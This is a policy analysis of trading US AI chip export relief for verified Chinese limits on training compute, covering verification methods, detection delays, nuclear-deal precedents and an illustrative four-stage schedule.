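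The United States also does not control every account. A Malaysian company that owns its data centre can keep serving Chinese customers with chips it already has, and Commerce's main threat is to stop selling it new ones. Data centres on American soil would be easier to police physically, but Commerce has few legal tools there because sales to companies operating in the United States are not exports (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The Carnegie analysis, which predates the November rule, also suggests a strategic case for leaving cloud access open, because it lets the US government see what Chinese technology companies are doing and gives it something to withhold later. That case depends on a legal power to close accounts, which Congress has not clearly provided. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block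 Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

If rental became the reward for compute limits, the November rule would make that reward easy to grant in parts. Commerce decides each application separately, expects about a hundred more applications a year, and has published no criteria for its decisions. It could approve one data centre at a time and refuse the next application after a small breach. The oil deliveries to North Korea never provided such a proportionate penalty. But without published criteria, China could not know in advance what would earn an approval.

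One-year licences for chip sales lapse by default, so a president could end relief by doing nothing, but China would keep the chips it had already received. Suppose the United States licensed 100,000 H200s, which compute about as fast as H100s, and let the licence lapse after a year. If the chips lasted another four years, China could use them for about 50 more training runs of 10^26 FLOP. North Korea, by contrast, burned each shipment of KEDO's oil and soon needed another. Chip sales are like the oil at first, but as China accumulates chips, they become more like a reactor that has already been handed over.

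Some members of Congress want the Commerce Department to track exported chips. Tracking would help the department find out whether a chip had moved, but would not let it switch the chip off.

A repealed control is easy to restore in principle. Commerce can impose a restriction in a day, as it did with the H20 letter. It has been slower with broader rules. In May 2025 it stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule that would have limited AI chip exports worldwide, and it took 18 months to issue a replacement. Politics can add to the delay, as it did before the US put North Korea back on the terrorism list.

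China can retaliate economically in a way that North Korea and Libya could not, which is a further obstacle to withdrawing relief. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China answered the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths. Both governments then shelved their measures. Asked on 16 November how hard to press Beijing, Trump said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." The United States may therefore leave legally reversible relief in place after a breach, since it could lose its supply of minerals by withdrawing it.

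Chipmaking tools last longest. Rhodium Group calls the controls on them "foundational", meaning they exist to hold back Chinese chip production, as opposed to "transactional" controls, which Washington imposes to bargain. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, still relies on foreign companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron to service its machines, so cutting off parts and technicians would do some damage. But engineers who learn to run a production line keep that knowledge, and Chinese toolmakers are improving.

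Tools are also the only form of relief that reduces the value of the others, because China would not need to buy or rent the chips it made with them. They might therefore win the largest concession, and the United States would be unwise to offer them early. It could instead promise not to tighten the existing controls. A bill introduced in April would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that such limits would probably be "a pretty big red line". Trump could offer to oppose the bill, but he could not guarantee its defeat, because the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

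### How fast relief loses its value

A reward loses bargaining value as the recipient finds substitutes. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that remote access to rented chips would supply about 24 percent of China's computing power at the end of 2026 and 31 percent a year later, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. It expected smuggling to supply another 7 percent by then. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts the rented computing power at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

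On these figures, China's total would rise from about 4 million H100-equivalents to about 9 million. Without any rental, it would still have about 6 million at the end of 2027, more than it had from all sources a year earlier. Restoring rental at that point would raise China's computing power by about 45 percent. If its other sources then doubled and the amount of rental on offer stayed the same, the gain would fall to about 23 percent.

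The estimates are rough. ChinaTalk put the rented share at more than a third in April and now puts it at about a fifth. But rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models. This share is more relevant to a deal about the largest training runs.

There is good evidence that American chips will stay valuable to China for some years. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's newest chip still trails Nvidia's 2022 H100. Feith also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as Nvidia. He credits export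 controls with much of this gap, so his figures also support an argument for keeping them.

Other evidence suggests that the value will fall. Rhodium Group argues that China has treated self-reliance as a matter of survival since the United States tightened its controls in October 2022, and that no partial relief will change this. Huawei is reportedly developing software that lets programs written for Nvidia's chips run on Huawei's, which would remove one of the main reasons to stay with Nvidia. The Trump administration's approach in 2025 may also have encouraged Chinese chipmakers. If Washington allows exports of better chips whenever Chinese chips improve, Beijing can get both better Chinese chips and better American ones by supporting Huawei.

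80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's, but finds that Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months. The article attributes the small lag to American help, including American chips, which would make relief worth more. Another possible explanation is that computing power matters less than the hardware gap suggests, which would make relief worth less. If Commerce enforces the November rule for long enough, its effect should help show which explanation is right.

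The value of chip sales as a concession depends on the gap between Chinese chips and the ones Washington is prepared to offer. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing Huawei instead with Nvidia's best chip, which the United States does not sell to China. The H200 has the speed of a 2022 chip with more memory, so once Huawei can make comparable chips in quantity, the H200 will be worth little as a reward, however far ahead Nvidia's newest products are. Trump suggested in November that the United States might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, when those chips are no longer the most advanced. If the United States always offers chips several years behind the best, its offers will keep their value only if Chinese chips are even further behind.

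China knows more than the United States about Huawei's future output. In 2025, estimates of Huawei's annual production ranged from 200,000 AI chips to more than 700,000, partly because the company had secretly obtained components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through other companies. China also has a reason to seem less interested in American chips than it is, because it can then ask for more of them in return for a smaller compute limit.

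## Compute limits: what China could do first and how it would be checked

China could accept a compute limit in steps, much as North Korea's concessions began with a freeze and were supposed to end in dismantlement. China has not offered any of the steps below, so the table gives only estimates of what China would give up at each step and how quickly it could undo it.

| Step | What it would cost China | What it would reveal | How fast China could undo it |
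| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declare data centres | Little money, some secrecy | Where the large sites are and roughly how big | It could stop updates at once, but the locations would stay known |
| Admit inspectors | Foreign access to sensitive buildings | Whether the declared sites match the declaration | In a day, by expelling them |
| Register chips | Secrecy about smuggled and Chinese-made chips | How many chips each site has, of what type and how they connect | It could stop reporting at once, but moving the chips would take longer |
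| Cap training runs | The larger models its companies would have trained | Something about what the chips run, depending on the method | A new run could start the same day and finish in weeks |
| Put chips under joint custody or disable them | Control of the chips and the work they would have done | Little beyond the register | From hours for sealed chips to years for destroyed ones |

The order is rough, because the first four steps leave every chip running and under Chinese control. China could end any of them within days, as North Korea did when it expelled inspectors in 2002 and 2009. It could not recover the information it had given away, or the months its companies had spent training smaller models than they wanted to.

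### From declarations to joint custody

China would reveal little by declaring its large sites. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think intelligence services can probably already locate data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The declaration would be more useful as a baseline. Once China had said its list was complete, any large site missing from it would be a breach, and the United States would not need to prove what the chips there were doing.

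The United States and China should write rules of access for inspectors before either makes a concession that depends on those rules, as the failed 2008 talks with North Korea showed. Military sites would be the hardest to open. The draft agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow sensitive sites to use more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access.

Under the same draft, each country would keep a register of every chip cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. Countries would have 120 days to complete it, would update it at least every 90 days, and would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the agreement's technical body had certified its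 destruction.

A chip register would require China to reveal more than a list of buildings would. Serial numbers on smuggled Nvidia chips could help American investigators trace the sellers, and a count of Huawei's chips would reveal the company's output, which outsiders now have to estimate. China might therefore want the United States to promise not to use the register to enforce its export controls.

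Scher and colleagues also consider starting with the largest sites. Countries would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days. This would suit a phased deal and give inspectors time to build capacity, but it would give the owners of smaller sites longer to hide chips.

Joint custody would mean that chips run only while both governments agree. In the simplest version, which needs no new technology, crews switch the chips off, inspectors seal the racks, and cameras monitor them. China could break the seals and restart the chips within hours or days, so this would resemble the freeze at Yongbyon. Scher and Thiergart rate cutting a data centre's power as highly feasible within a year, though it would disrupt any other important services run from the same building. Moving the chips to a third country, much as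 American teams shipped out Libya's centrifuges, would be far harder to reverse.

Custody built into the chips is further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Remote off-switches still require research and development. A lock that opens only when several governments approve a training run is speculative, because nobody has built a prototype.

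The political objection to off-switches may last longer than the technical one. If the United States controlled the switch, it would have power over any Chinese industry that used the chips, and Ansari points out that the IAEA has never been able to disable a nuclear plant remotely. Requiring both governments to approve any use of the switch would ease this objection, but it would also let China veto using the switch to punish it.

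### The thresholds in the draft agreement

The November 2025 draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. It would bind the United States and China equally and would not reward either with chips, so it is a better guide to what a limit might contain than to what China would accept in a trade.

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to report the run in advance, let officials examine its code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 would need no approval. The draft also bans runs above 10^23 FLOP that further train existing models, many of which originally took more than 10^24 FLOP to train.

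These numbers are low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the threshold for the proposed ban. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risks only above 10^25.

Developers often don't publish the size of their largest runs, so it has to be estimated from the hardware. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents existed in 2025. One with 100,000 could complete about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, 300 times the ban's limit. The gap has probably widened since, because the computation used in the largest runs has been doubling about every six months, according to Ansari.

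The draft sets a low threshold partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. The low threshold also leaves a margin for better methods, which have each year cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. For the same reason, the draft restricts research and lets its technical body lower the thresholds immediately, subject to approval within 30 days. A trade of chips for limits would probably not restrict research, so a fixed cap would constrain China less every year.

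Other proposals set the ban much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four with specific thresholds, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The threshold would largely determine how much China demands in return. A ban at 10^24 would stop China from training another DeepSeek-V3, so it would presumably demand a great deal. A ban at 10^27 might restrict China little for now, since a cluster of 100,000 H200s would need more than nine months to reach that total.

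Developers could also improve their models without breaking a cap on training. Ansari notes that they can improve a finished model with less than 1 percent of the computation used to train it, or let it compute for longer before it answers. American chips could therefore make Chinese AI more capable even if every company in China obeyed the cap.

### Checking declared sites

Published ratings of verification methods are based on different opponents. Scher and Thiergart consider a government that physically controls the chips and might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, consider methods the United States could use within about a year to enforce its export controls, mostly against smugglers and front companies. The table gives each paper's own ratings.

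| Method | Scher and Thiergart: feasibility and development time | Ansari: readiness | Avellar and Grunewald: maturity and effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location: inspectors count chips | High, under 1 year | Currently deployable | Established, high |
| Location: timed signals from chips | High, 2–4 years | Near-term for software versions | Novel, high |
| User: identity checks on customers | Not compared here | Near-term | Established, medium |
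| Workload: limits on connections between chips | High, under 1 year | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it | Not compared here |
| Workload: re-running samples of declared work | Medium, 1–5 years | Requires R&D | Not compared here |
| Workload: secure processors that monitor chips | Medium, 2–5 years | Requires R&D | Not compared here |

**Location.** Counting chips is the most developed method, but a count can be wrong if inspectors only read labels. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly used dummy servers with manufacturer labels to stand in for the missing machines during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that equipment works. They also suggest asking owners at short notice to send back particular chips, which owners can't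 do if they have passed those chips on.

Timed signals would reduce the need for visits. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded challenge and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

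The papers disagree about when this would be ready because a smuggler and a government pose different problems. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could protect their keys from the most capable governments, so their estimate of two to four years is the safer one for a deal with China. Ansari is somewhat more optimistic about withstanding physical attacks in general, because even a government would struggle to break into thousands of chips one by one.

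**Users.** A national cap would apply to every company in China, so the user's identity matters most for chips abroad. Unless the cap covered rentals, a Chinese company could obey it at home and train a larger model on rented chips in Malaysia. Identity checks can screen a customer before a sale but cannot show who uses the chips afterwards. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors also examine how much computing capacity cloud companies assign to each customer. Nobody yet does this to enforce export controls.

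**Workloads.** Training a model and running one use the same arithmetic on the same chips, so inspectors who can count the chips still may not know what the chips are being used for. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large updates, whereas a group that answers text questions sends out very little. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. They could then use cameras to check whether anyone had rewired the chips, without having to read any code.

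This is probably the best method available soon, but it has two weaknesses. It could obstruct permitted work with images and video, which moves more data than work with text. Developers are also learning to train models over slower connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The largest models are far bigger, and it is unclear whether these methods can train them.

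Software can also try to recognise a workload from its power use and network traffic. In research that Ansari cites, such software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to deceive it. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors read the code briefly while sensors record what a permitted workload looks like. Inspectors could then compare later readings with that record and ask to see the code again only if they differed.

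Stronger proof would come from rerunning samples of the declared work in a data centre that both governments trust and comparing the results. This would require access to models and code that China may guard as closely as military secrets, and the two governments would first have to build a data centre that neither suspected of leaking them.

A secure processor could eventually monitor each chip from inside a sealed case. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into the chips themselves would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. The add-on would be faster mainly because existing chips would not need to be replaced. Even so, a deal signed in 2027 would have to rely at first on inspectors, cameras and limits on connections.

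### How detection delay limits the size of a step

Detection delay is the time between a breach and the moment the other side learns of it. The computation that a cheat could complete in that time is the other side's exposure:

exposure = chips × speed × utilisation × detection delay

An H200-class chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP a second. The share of peak speed that chips reach in practice is called utilisation. If a violation went unnoticed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, 100,000 of these chips at 40 percent utilisation could complete about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, and 10,000 chips could complete about 3 × 10^25.

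Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit calculations, which double a chip's speed. Those assumptions would make the exposure 2.5 times as large. The table keeps the more cautious 40 percent utilisation and shows how long a cluster would need to reach three possible caps.

| Chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
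| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Negotiators can limit undetected training mainly through the number of chips and the time it takes to detect a breach. They can do little about the speed of a chip, and a cheat would use its chips as efficiently as it could. Suppose the United States were willing to risk 10^26 FLOP of undetected training. If its checks took 90 days to expose a breach, it could allow a cluster of about 32,000 chips. With a delay of 30 days it could allow 96,000, and with a delay of one week about 410,000. Each step should therefore be only as large as the checks already in operation can support, not those the parties hope to have later.

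Chips also accumulate, so if every step adds 30,000 chips to the same cluster and the delay stays at 90 days, the second step doubles the exposure and the third triples it. To keep the exposure constant, the delay would have to fall to 45 days and then to 30. China's existing chips also add to the exposure if they can be used in the same run, so checks on its largest clusters would have to come before large new deliveries.

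Inspectors can reduce the exposure by accounting for what the chips did. A cluster of 10,000 chips can complete about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If inspectors confirm that the cluster spent 95 percent of its working time on permitted tasks, the remaining time is enough for about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is too little to exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP but enough to violate the draft's ban at 10^24. Accounting this precise is hard because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, and so do more work than the declared task required.

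Inspectors would have less time to catch a violation of a training cap than nuclear inspectors had at Yongbyon. The reactor there took about a year to make one bomb's worth of plutonium, so an inspector who discovered a restart after three months would still have caught it before there was enough for a bomb. In the same three months, 100,000 chips could finish three training runs of 10^26 FLOP. A company can also copy a finished model to other sites within hours or days, whereas plutonium has to be physically moved. Checks on a training cap are therefore useful mainly if they catch a run before it ends.

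### Undeclared sites

Inspectors at a declared site might detect a breach within a few days, but a breach at a secret site could go undetected for years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the number of chips needed for a breach falls, finding hidden chips is more likely to fail than preventing misuse of monitored chips or keeping track of new ones.

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings. In the one analysis behind this figure, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better because they can combine images with other information. But Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a site with 10,000 or even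 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner were actively hiding it.

Sales records set a rough upper limit. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

They are more confident about tracking new chips, because a few companies outside China make nearly all the advanced ones and the machines that produce them. This would help less in a deal with China, because its own factories could supply a hidden site. The United States could track their output only if China admitted inspectors to those factories as well, which would be a further and probably major concession.

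In North Korea, too, inspectors quickly confirmed that the declared plants had stopped, but they had no way to find enrichment elsewhere. In Libya, the teams missed filled chemical munitions. Chips are harder to track than nuclear material in one respect, because they give off no radiation for border detectors to pick up.

Interviews and programmes that protect whistleblowers may reveal what satellites miss. Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective, and a large secret project would need many skilled staff who could report it. Both probably work less well in a country where employees risk severe punishment for talking to foreigners.

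Hidden sites limit how low the cap can practically be set. A thousand hidden chips could exceed the draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and satellites would probably never find them. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to exceed a ban at 10^26 FLOP, and it would be large enough that satellites might find it. The higher cap is much easier to verify, but it permits far larger models. If methods keep improving at the recent rate, a run just under that cap would achieve about nine times as much in two years as it does today.

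## Relief before, alongside or after verified limits

The United States would have to decide how much chip relief to give while it could verify only part of a compute limit. Any claim about how the two governments would behave in such a trade is an inference from the nuclear cases, bargaining theory or how they have handled chips so far.

### Relief first

The best argument for granting relief before limits are verified is that waiting could weaken American leverage. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes a "strategy of leverage" that would trade American computing power for concessions from other countries. Its supporters want to use that leverage before Chinese chip production erodes it. The paper is mainly about countries such as the Gulf states, but the point applies even more directly to China, which is building the substitutes. If the United States withheld all relief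 until it could fully verify a limit, Huawei might by then be making chips as good as the ones on offer.

Relief might also build trust. After four years of controls, Chinese officials have reason to suspect that the United States wants to hold China back whatever China agrees to. A concession that a hostile United States would never make could weaken that suspicion. The writer Sebastian Mallaby goes further. According to a summary in Financial Radars' *Op-Ed* (2026), he thinks the AI race is already tied, chip bans are the wrong way to compete, and Washington should work with Beijing.

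None of the nuclear deals began with relief, so history offers little support for giving relief before verified limits. The closest example is North Korea's removal from the US terrorism list in October 2008, which gained about six months but no written verification rules.

The United States also gave relief first when it opened H20 and H200 sales to China, and no limit followed. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the two presidents had signed nothing on AI at their May summit and that the licensed chips were still not moving. But this is a poor test of giving relief first, because the United States never asked for a limit and attached commercial terms instead. *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (Brookings, 2026) lists a 25 percent share for the government, checks on customers,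 and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Chinese officials could easily have seen this as a business offer rather than a gesture of good faith.

The main objection to early relief is that the United States cannot take back chips once they are delivered. Liza Tobin, who worked on China policy at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, told The Wire China that the H20 decision gave China a "bridge" between its present shortage and its goal of self-reliance. If she is right, early relief would supply China during the years when it most needs American chips, leaving it with less reason to accept a limit afterwards.

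Trust might not improve either. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that Chinese authorities see American chips as a vulnerability that the United States could exploit at any time. If so, they are unlikely to treat an offer of chips as a favour.

Relief first could still work on a small scale if the United States offered something it could withdraw, said publicly what it hoped to get in return, and set an expiry date. For example, it could reopen some rentals for six months. If China had declared nothing by then, the licences would lapse, though Chinese companies would keep any models they had trained in the meantime.

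### Relief after

If the United States gives relief only after it has verified a limit, it keeps all its leverage until China has complied. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains the most developed plan of this kind. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for the largest training runs and monitor compliance. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, member countries would export large quantities of leading AI chips only to states they had found compliant with those safeguards. The NPT restricts nuclear exports in a similar way. The members could reassess an excluded state that changed its practices.

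Such an agreement would need only a few suppliers to cooperate. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He also argues that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is soon out of date. A state that broke the rules would therefore lose access to something it still needed, and the deal would not have the last step that makes the ten-step model unravel.

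Two other proposals use the same incentive. The Chips for Peace framework, published by Lawfare, depends on the United States and its allies being able to keep chips and data centres from states that do not comply. A draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would let members buy chips under monitoring and ban sales to everyone else.

Belfield's point about stockpiling is weaker when the safeguard is a fixed cap. A company needs new chips every few years to lead the field, but it can exceed 10^26 FLOP with old ones. His plan also assumes that the suppliers stay united. Scher and Thiergart consider a similar arrangement, with a shared list of restricted countries and licences from an international authority, and think it would be difficult to protect against a member that later decided to break it.

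In 2024 Belfield could also present his agreement as a way out for countries that the controls cut off completely. The H200 licences have since made that offer less attractive to China.

Among the nuclear cases, the Iran deal supports this order better than Libya's does, because most of Iran's relief came after verification, while much of Libya's came before it.

China is much stronger than Libya was, and the United States has no obvious way to make it go first. China has its own chip industry and can restrict minerals that American companies need. But China would risk less by going first than Libya did. A cap would leave every Chinese chip in place, so if the United States defaulted, China could resume its largest training runs the next day, having lost some secrecy and time.

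The length of the wait is a bigger problem. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the stronger checks on workloads would take from one to five years, so if the limits had to be "verified in full" first, China might not get its first chip until 2030 or later. By then the relief might be worth little, and the limit might be worth less too. Scher and colleagues thought that their draft agreement would have been technically sufficient in late 2025, but that progress in AI would make it less effective.

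China would also have reason to doubt that the relief would arrive. The Emirati company G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment as it sought access to American technology. Winter-Levy writes that Microsoft, G42's partner, then complained about how long the United States took to license the components. Emirati sources told him that the Chinese government cited the delay as evidence that the United States was unreliable.

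The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is another warning that a promised reward can be withdrawn. The rule encouraged governments to adopt American standards and protections in exchange for chips, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis. The Commerce Department dropped it four months later, so a government that had started to meet its conditions would no longer have gained anything by doing so.

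Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies, without China, is more likely than one that includes it, so his plan may be more useful for third countries that want American chips than as a bargain between the United States and China. For China, relief after verified limits could work if the limits were few, inspectors could confirm them within months, an outside body judged the result, and American law required delivery on a set date. Even then, China would most readily accept a cap that hardly restricted it.

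### Relief alongside

When the two sides trade concessions one step at a time, each risks losing only about one step. Gaddafi completed the Lockerbie settlement this way over five years. The first exchange of 2007, in which North Korea shut down Yongbyon for 50,000 tonnes of oil, also worked, though three months late.

Chip relief suits this order better than the reactors in the Agreed Framework did, because the United States can rent or sell chips in almost any quantity. The two countries can also measure chip relief and compute limits in the same unit, whereas the Six-Party Talks had no common unit. If inspectors find an undeclared site with the computing power of 5,000 H100s, the United States can subtract 5,000 H100-equivalents from what it supplies.

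A common unit is more useful for setting penalties than for setting the terms of an exchange, because it can't determine how many chips China should receive for revealing where a data centre is. The two sides could easily start arguing again over which had done more. China would probably count the buildings it had opened, and the United States would count the share of Chinese computing power it had inspected.

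The two governments could avoid such disputes by not matching steps at all. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "parallel" actions, and *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) adopts the idea for the safety talks. Each government would take the precautions it thought wise and tell the other about them, and neither would act only because the other had. The paper cites Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This approach can work for measures that both governments want anyway, but it is unlikely to produce a compute limit, because China has little reason to open its data centres to foreigners without a reward.

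Granting relief alongside verified limits is the most plausible order for the United States and China, because neither can force the other to go first and because the checks will improve gradually. China should provide information slightly before each delivery of chips, since the United States cannot judge how many are safe to supply until it knows what its inspectors can see. In return, the agreement should state in writing from the start what China will receive for each step.

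### Objections to any trade

Some experts oppose trading away chip controls in any order. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation", because leading AI will bring military and intelligence advantages that the United States should never surrender. In the theory's terms, he fears a shift in power too large for any concession to offset. This is a good reason to keep the best chips and chipmaking equipment out of a deal. It is a weaker argument against renting China access to small amounts of computing power, and a verified cap on China's largest training runs would help protect the US lead he wants to keep. He could fairly reply that nobody can yet verify such a cap at hidden sites.

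MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI talks to stay a modest exchange between technical experts. They say the United States should not even consider giving China better chips in return for restrictions on its open-source models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, is more ambitious and wants safety agreements that would limit both countries' AI to some degree, but he too would keep export controls out of the talks.

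The events of November give some support to MacCarthy and Schonander's advice. Trump and Xi reached their agreement on military AI even though Commerce had issued its rule on rented chips three days earlier. A negotiation about chips would have been much less likely to survive that week. This is a reason to discuss any trade of chips for compute limits in a separate channel, which MacCarthy and Schonander would allow for talks on export controls. But an exchange of best practices will not produce a compute limit.

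R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* advises the United States to talk with China but sign nothing, and cites two treaties as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, but Japan withdrew in 1934, leaving the other navies organised around limits it no longer accepted. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

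R Street blames both failures on weak verification and how little countries lost by defecting, but Japan left openly, so better verification would not have helped. The Biological Weapons Convention is a better parallel. It had no inspection system, and Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied against adding one in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets. The convention therefore shows what happens without inspections but provides little evidence of how well inspections work.

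R Street also says that AI has nothing equivalent to naval tonnage. This is partly right, because inspectors can count chips much as they counted ships, but they can't tell from the count what the chips are doing. R Street's warning about one-sided restraint would apply in full if China demanded an equal cap on American companies, which it probably would.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls have limited value because smuggling is widespread, better methods let developers do more with less computing power, and countries also compete on how widely they use AI. These points make relief worth less to China, but they also make a compute limit worth less to the United States. Each side would therefore give up and gain less, which would not necessarily make the trade a bad one. Chatham House still recommends compute thresholds and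 checks on who uses large models through the cloud, so it evidently thinks computing power matters.

The Brookings commentary from February 2026 proposed easing controls without asking for a compute limit in return, on the grounds that AI progress had levelled off. That premise lasted only until April, when, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount, the American company Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos model publicly after the model found previously unknown weaknesses in software.

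Politics is also an obstacle. Kyle Chan of Brookings considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

### A four-stage schedule

The schedule below, including its quantities and deadlines, is invented. It caps any Chinese training run at 10^26 FLOP and assumes that the United States would risk the same amount of undetected training on the chips it supplies. At 40 percent utilisation, one H100-class chip would take 2.9 million days to do that much training. The number of chips multiplied by the days needed to detect a breach must therefore stay below 2.9 million.

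| Stage | What China does first | Who verifies it | Deadline | American relief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Declaration | Lists every data centre above 10,000 H100-equivalents and signs access rules for all later stages | A joint office, with each government's intelligence as a cross-check | List within 60 days, licences 30 days later | Rental of 50,000 H100-equivalents, renewable every six months |
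| 2. Inspection | Lets inspectors count and register the chips at 20 sites they choose | Auditors whom both governments accredit | Visits within six months, delivery 60 days later | One batch of 15,000 H100-equivalents |
| 3. Verified cap | Keeps all runs below 10^26 FLOP for six months, then continues | Resident inspectors with cameras and limits on connections between chips | First delivery 60 days after they certify the six months, then yearly | Up to 100,000 H100-equivalents a year for three years |
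| 4. Durable limits | Writes the cap into law and opens its chip factories to inspectors | The same inspectors, with a permanent office | After three years under the cap, with one year for each side to change its rules | A published rule that permits yearly sales for as long as China complies |

The next table shows the most each side could lose at each stage. If China breaches the deal secretly, the United States' loss is the training China does before inspectors notice. If China openly expels the inspectors and keeps the chips, the loss is all the work those chips can still do. The estimates assume that a chip lasts four years.

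| Stage | Most China could lose | Most the United States could lose | After a Chinese breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Secrecy about its large sites | 5 × 10^25 FLOP of secret training | The rental quota falls by the size of any undeclared site, and accounts close if China does not explain it in 30 days |
| 2 | Secrecy about smuggled and Chinese-made chips at 20 sites | Just under 10^26 FLOP in secret, or about seven runs of that size after an open breach | The quota falls by the number of missing chips, and the next stage waits |
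| 3 | Its larger models, for as long as it waits for a late batch | 9 × 10^25 FLOP in secret, or up to 160 runs of 10^26 FLOP after an open breach | The next batch shrinks, and a second breach cancels it |
| 4 | Secrecy about its chip production | Case-by-case control over sales, and the chips already delivered | Licensing returns until inspectors certify compliance |

Rental comes first because it is the easiest relief to withdraw. Auditors would check the rented sites every month, so the 50,000 chips would use up 1.5 million of the 2.9 million chip-days. The auditors could start from records that the November rule already requires. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are Chinese and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also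 covers a foreign company that uses rented chips to train a model for a Chinese company, so China could not easily avoid the quota by having foreign companies do its training.

The second-stage batch uses most of what remains, because inspectors would visit only every 90 days and 15,000 chips over 90 days is 1.35 million chip-days. The chips would have to be better than H200s, which China can already buy under licence. About 6,500 of Nvidia's B200s would provide the same computing power as 15,000 H100s. For the calculation to be valid, any H200s that China bought under existing licences would have to count towards the same total.

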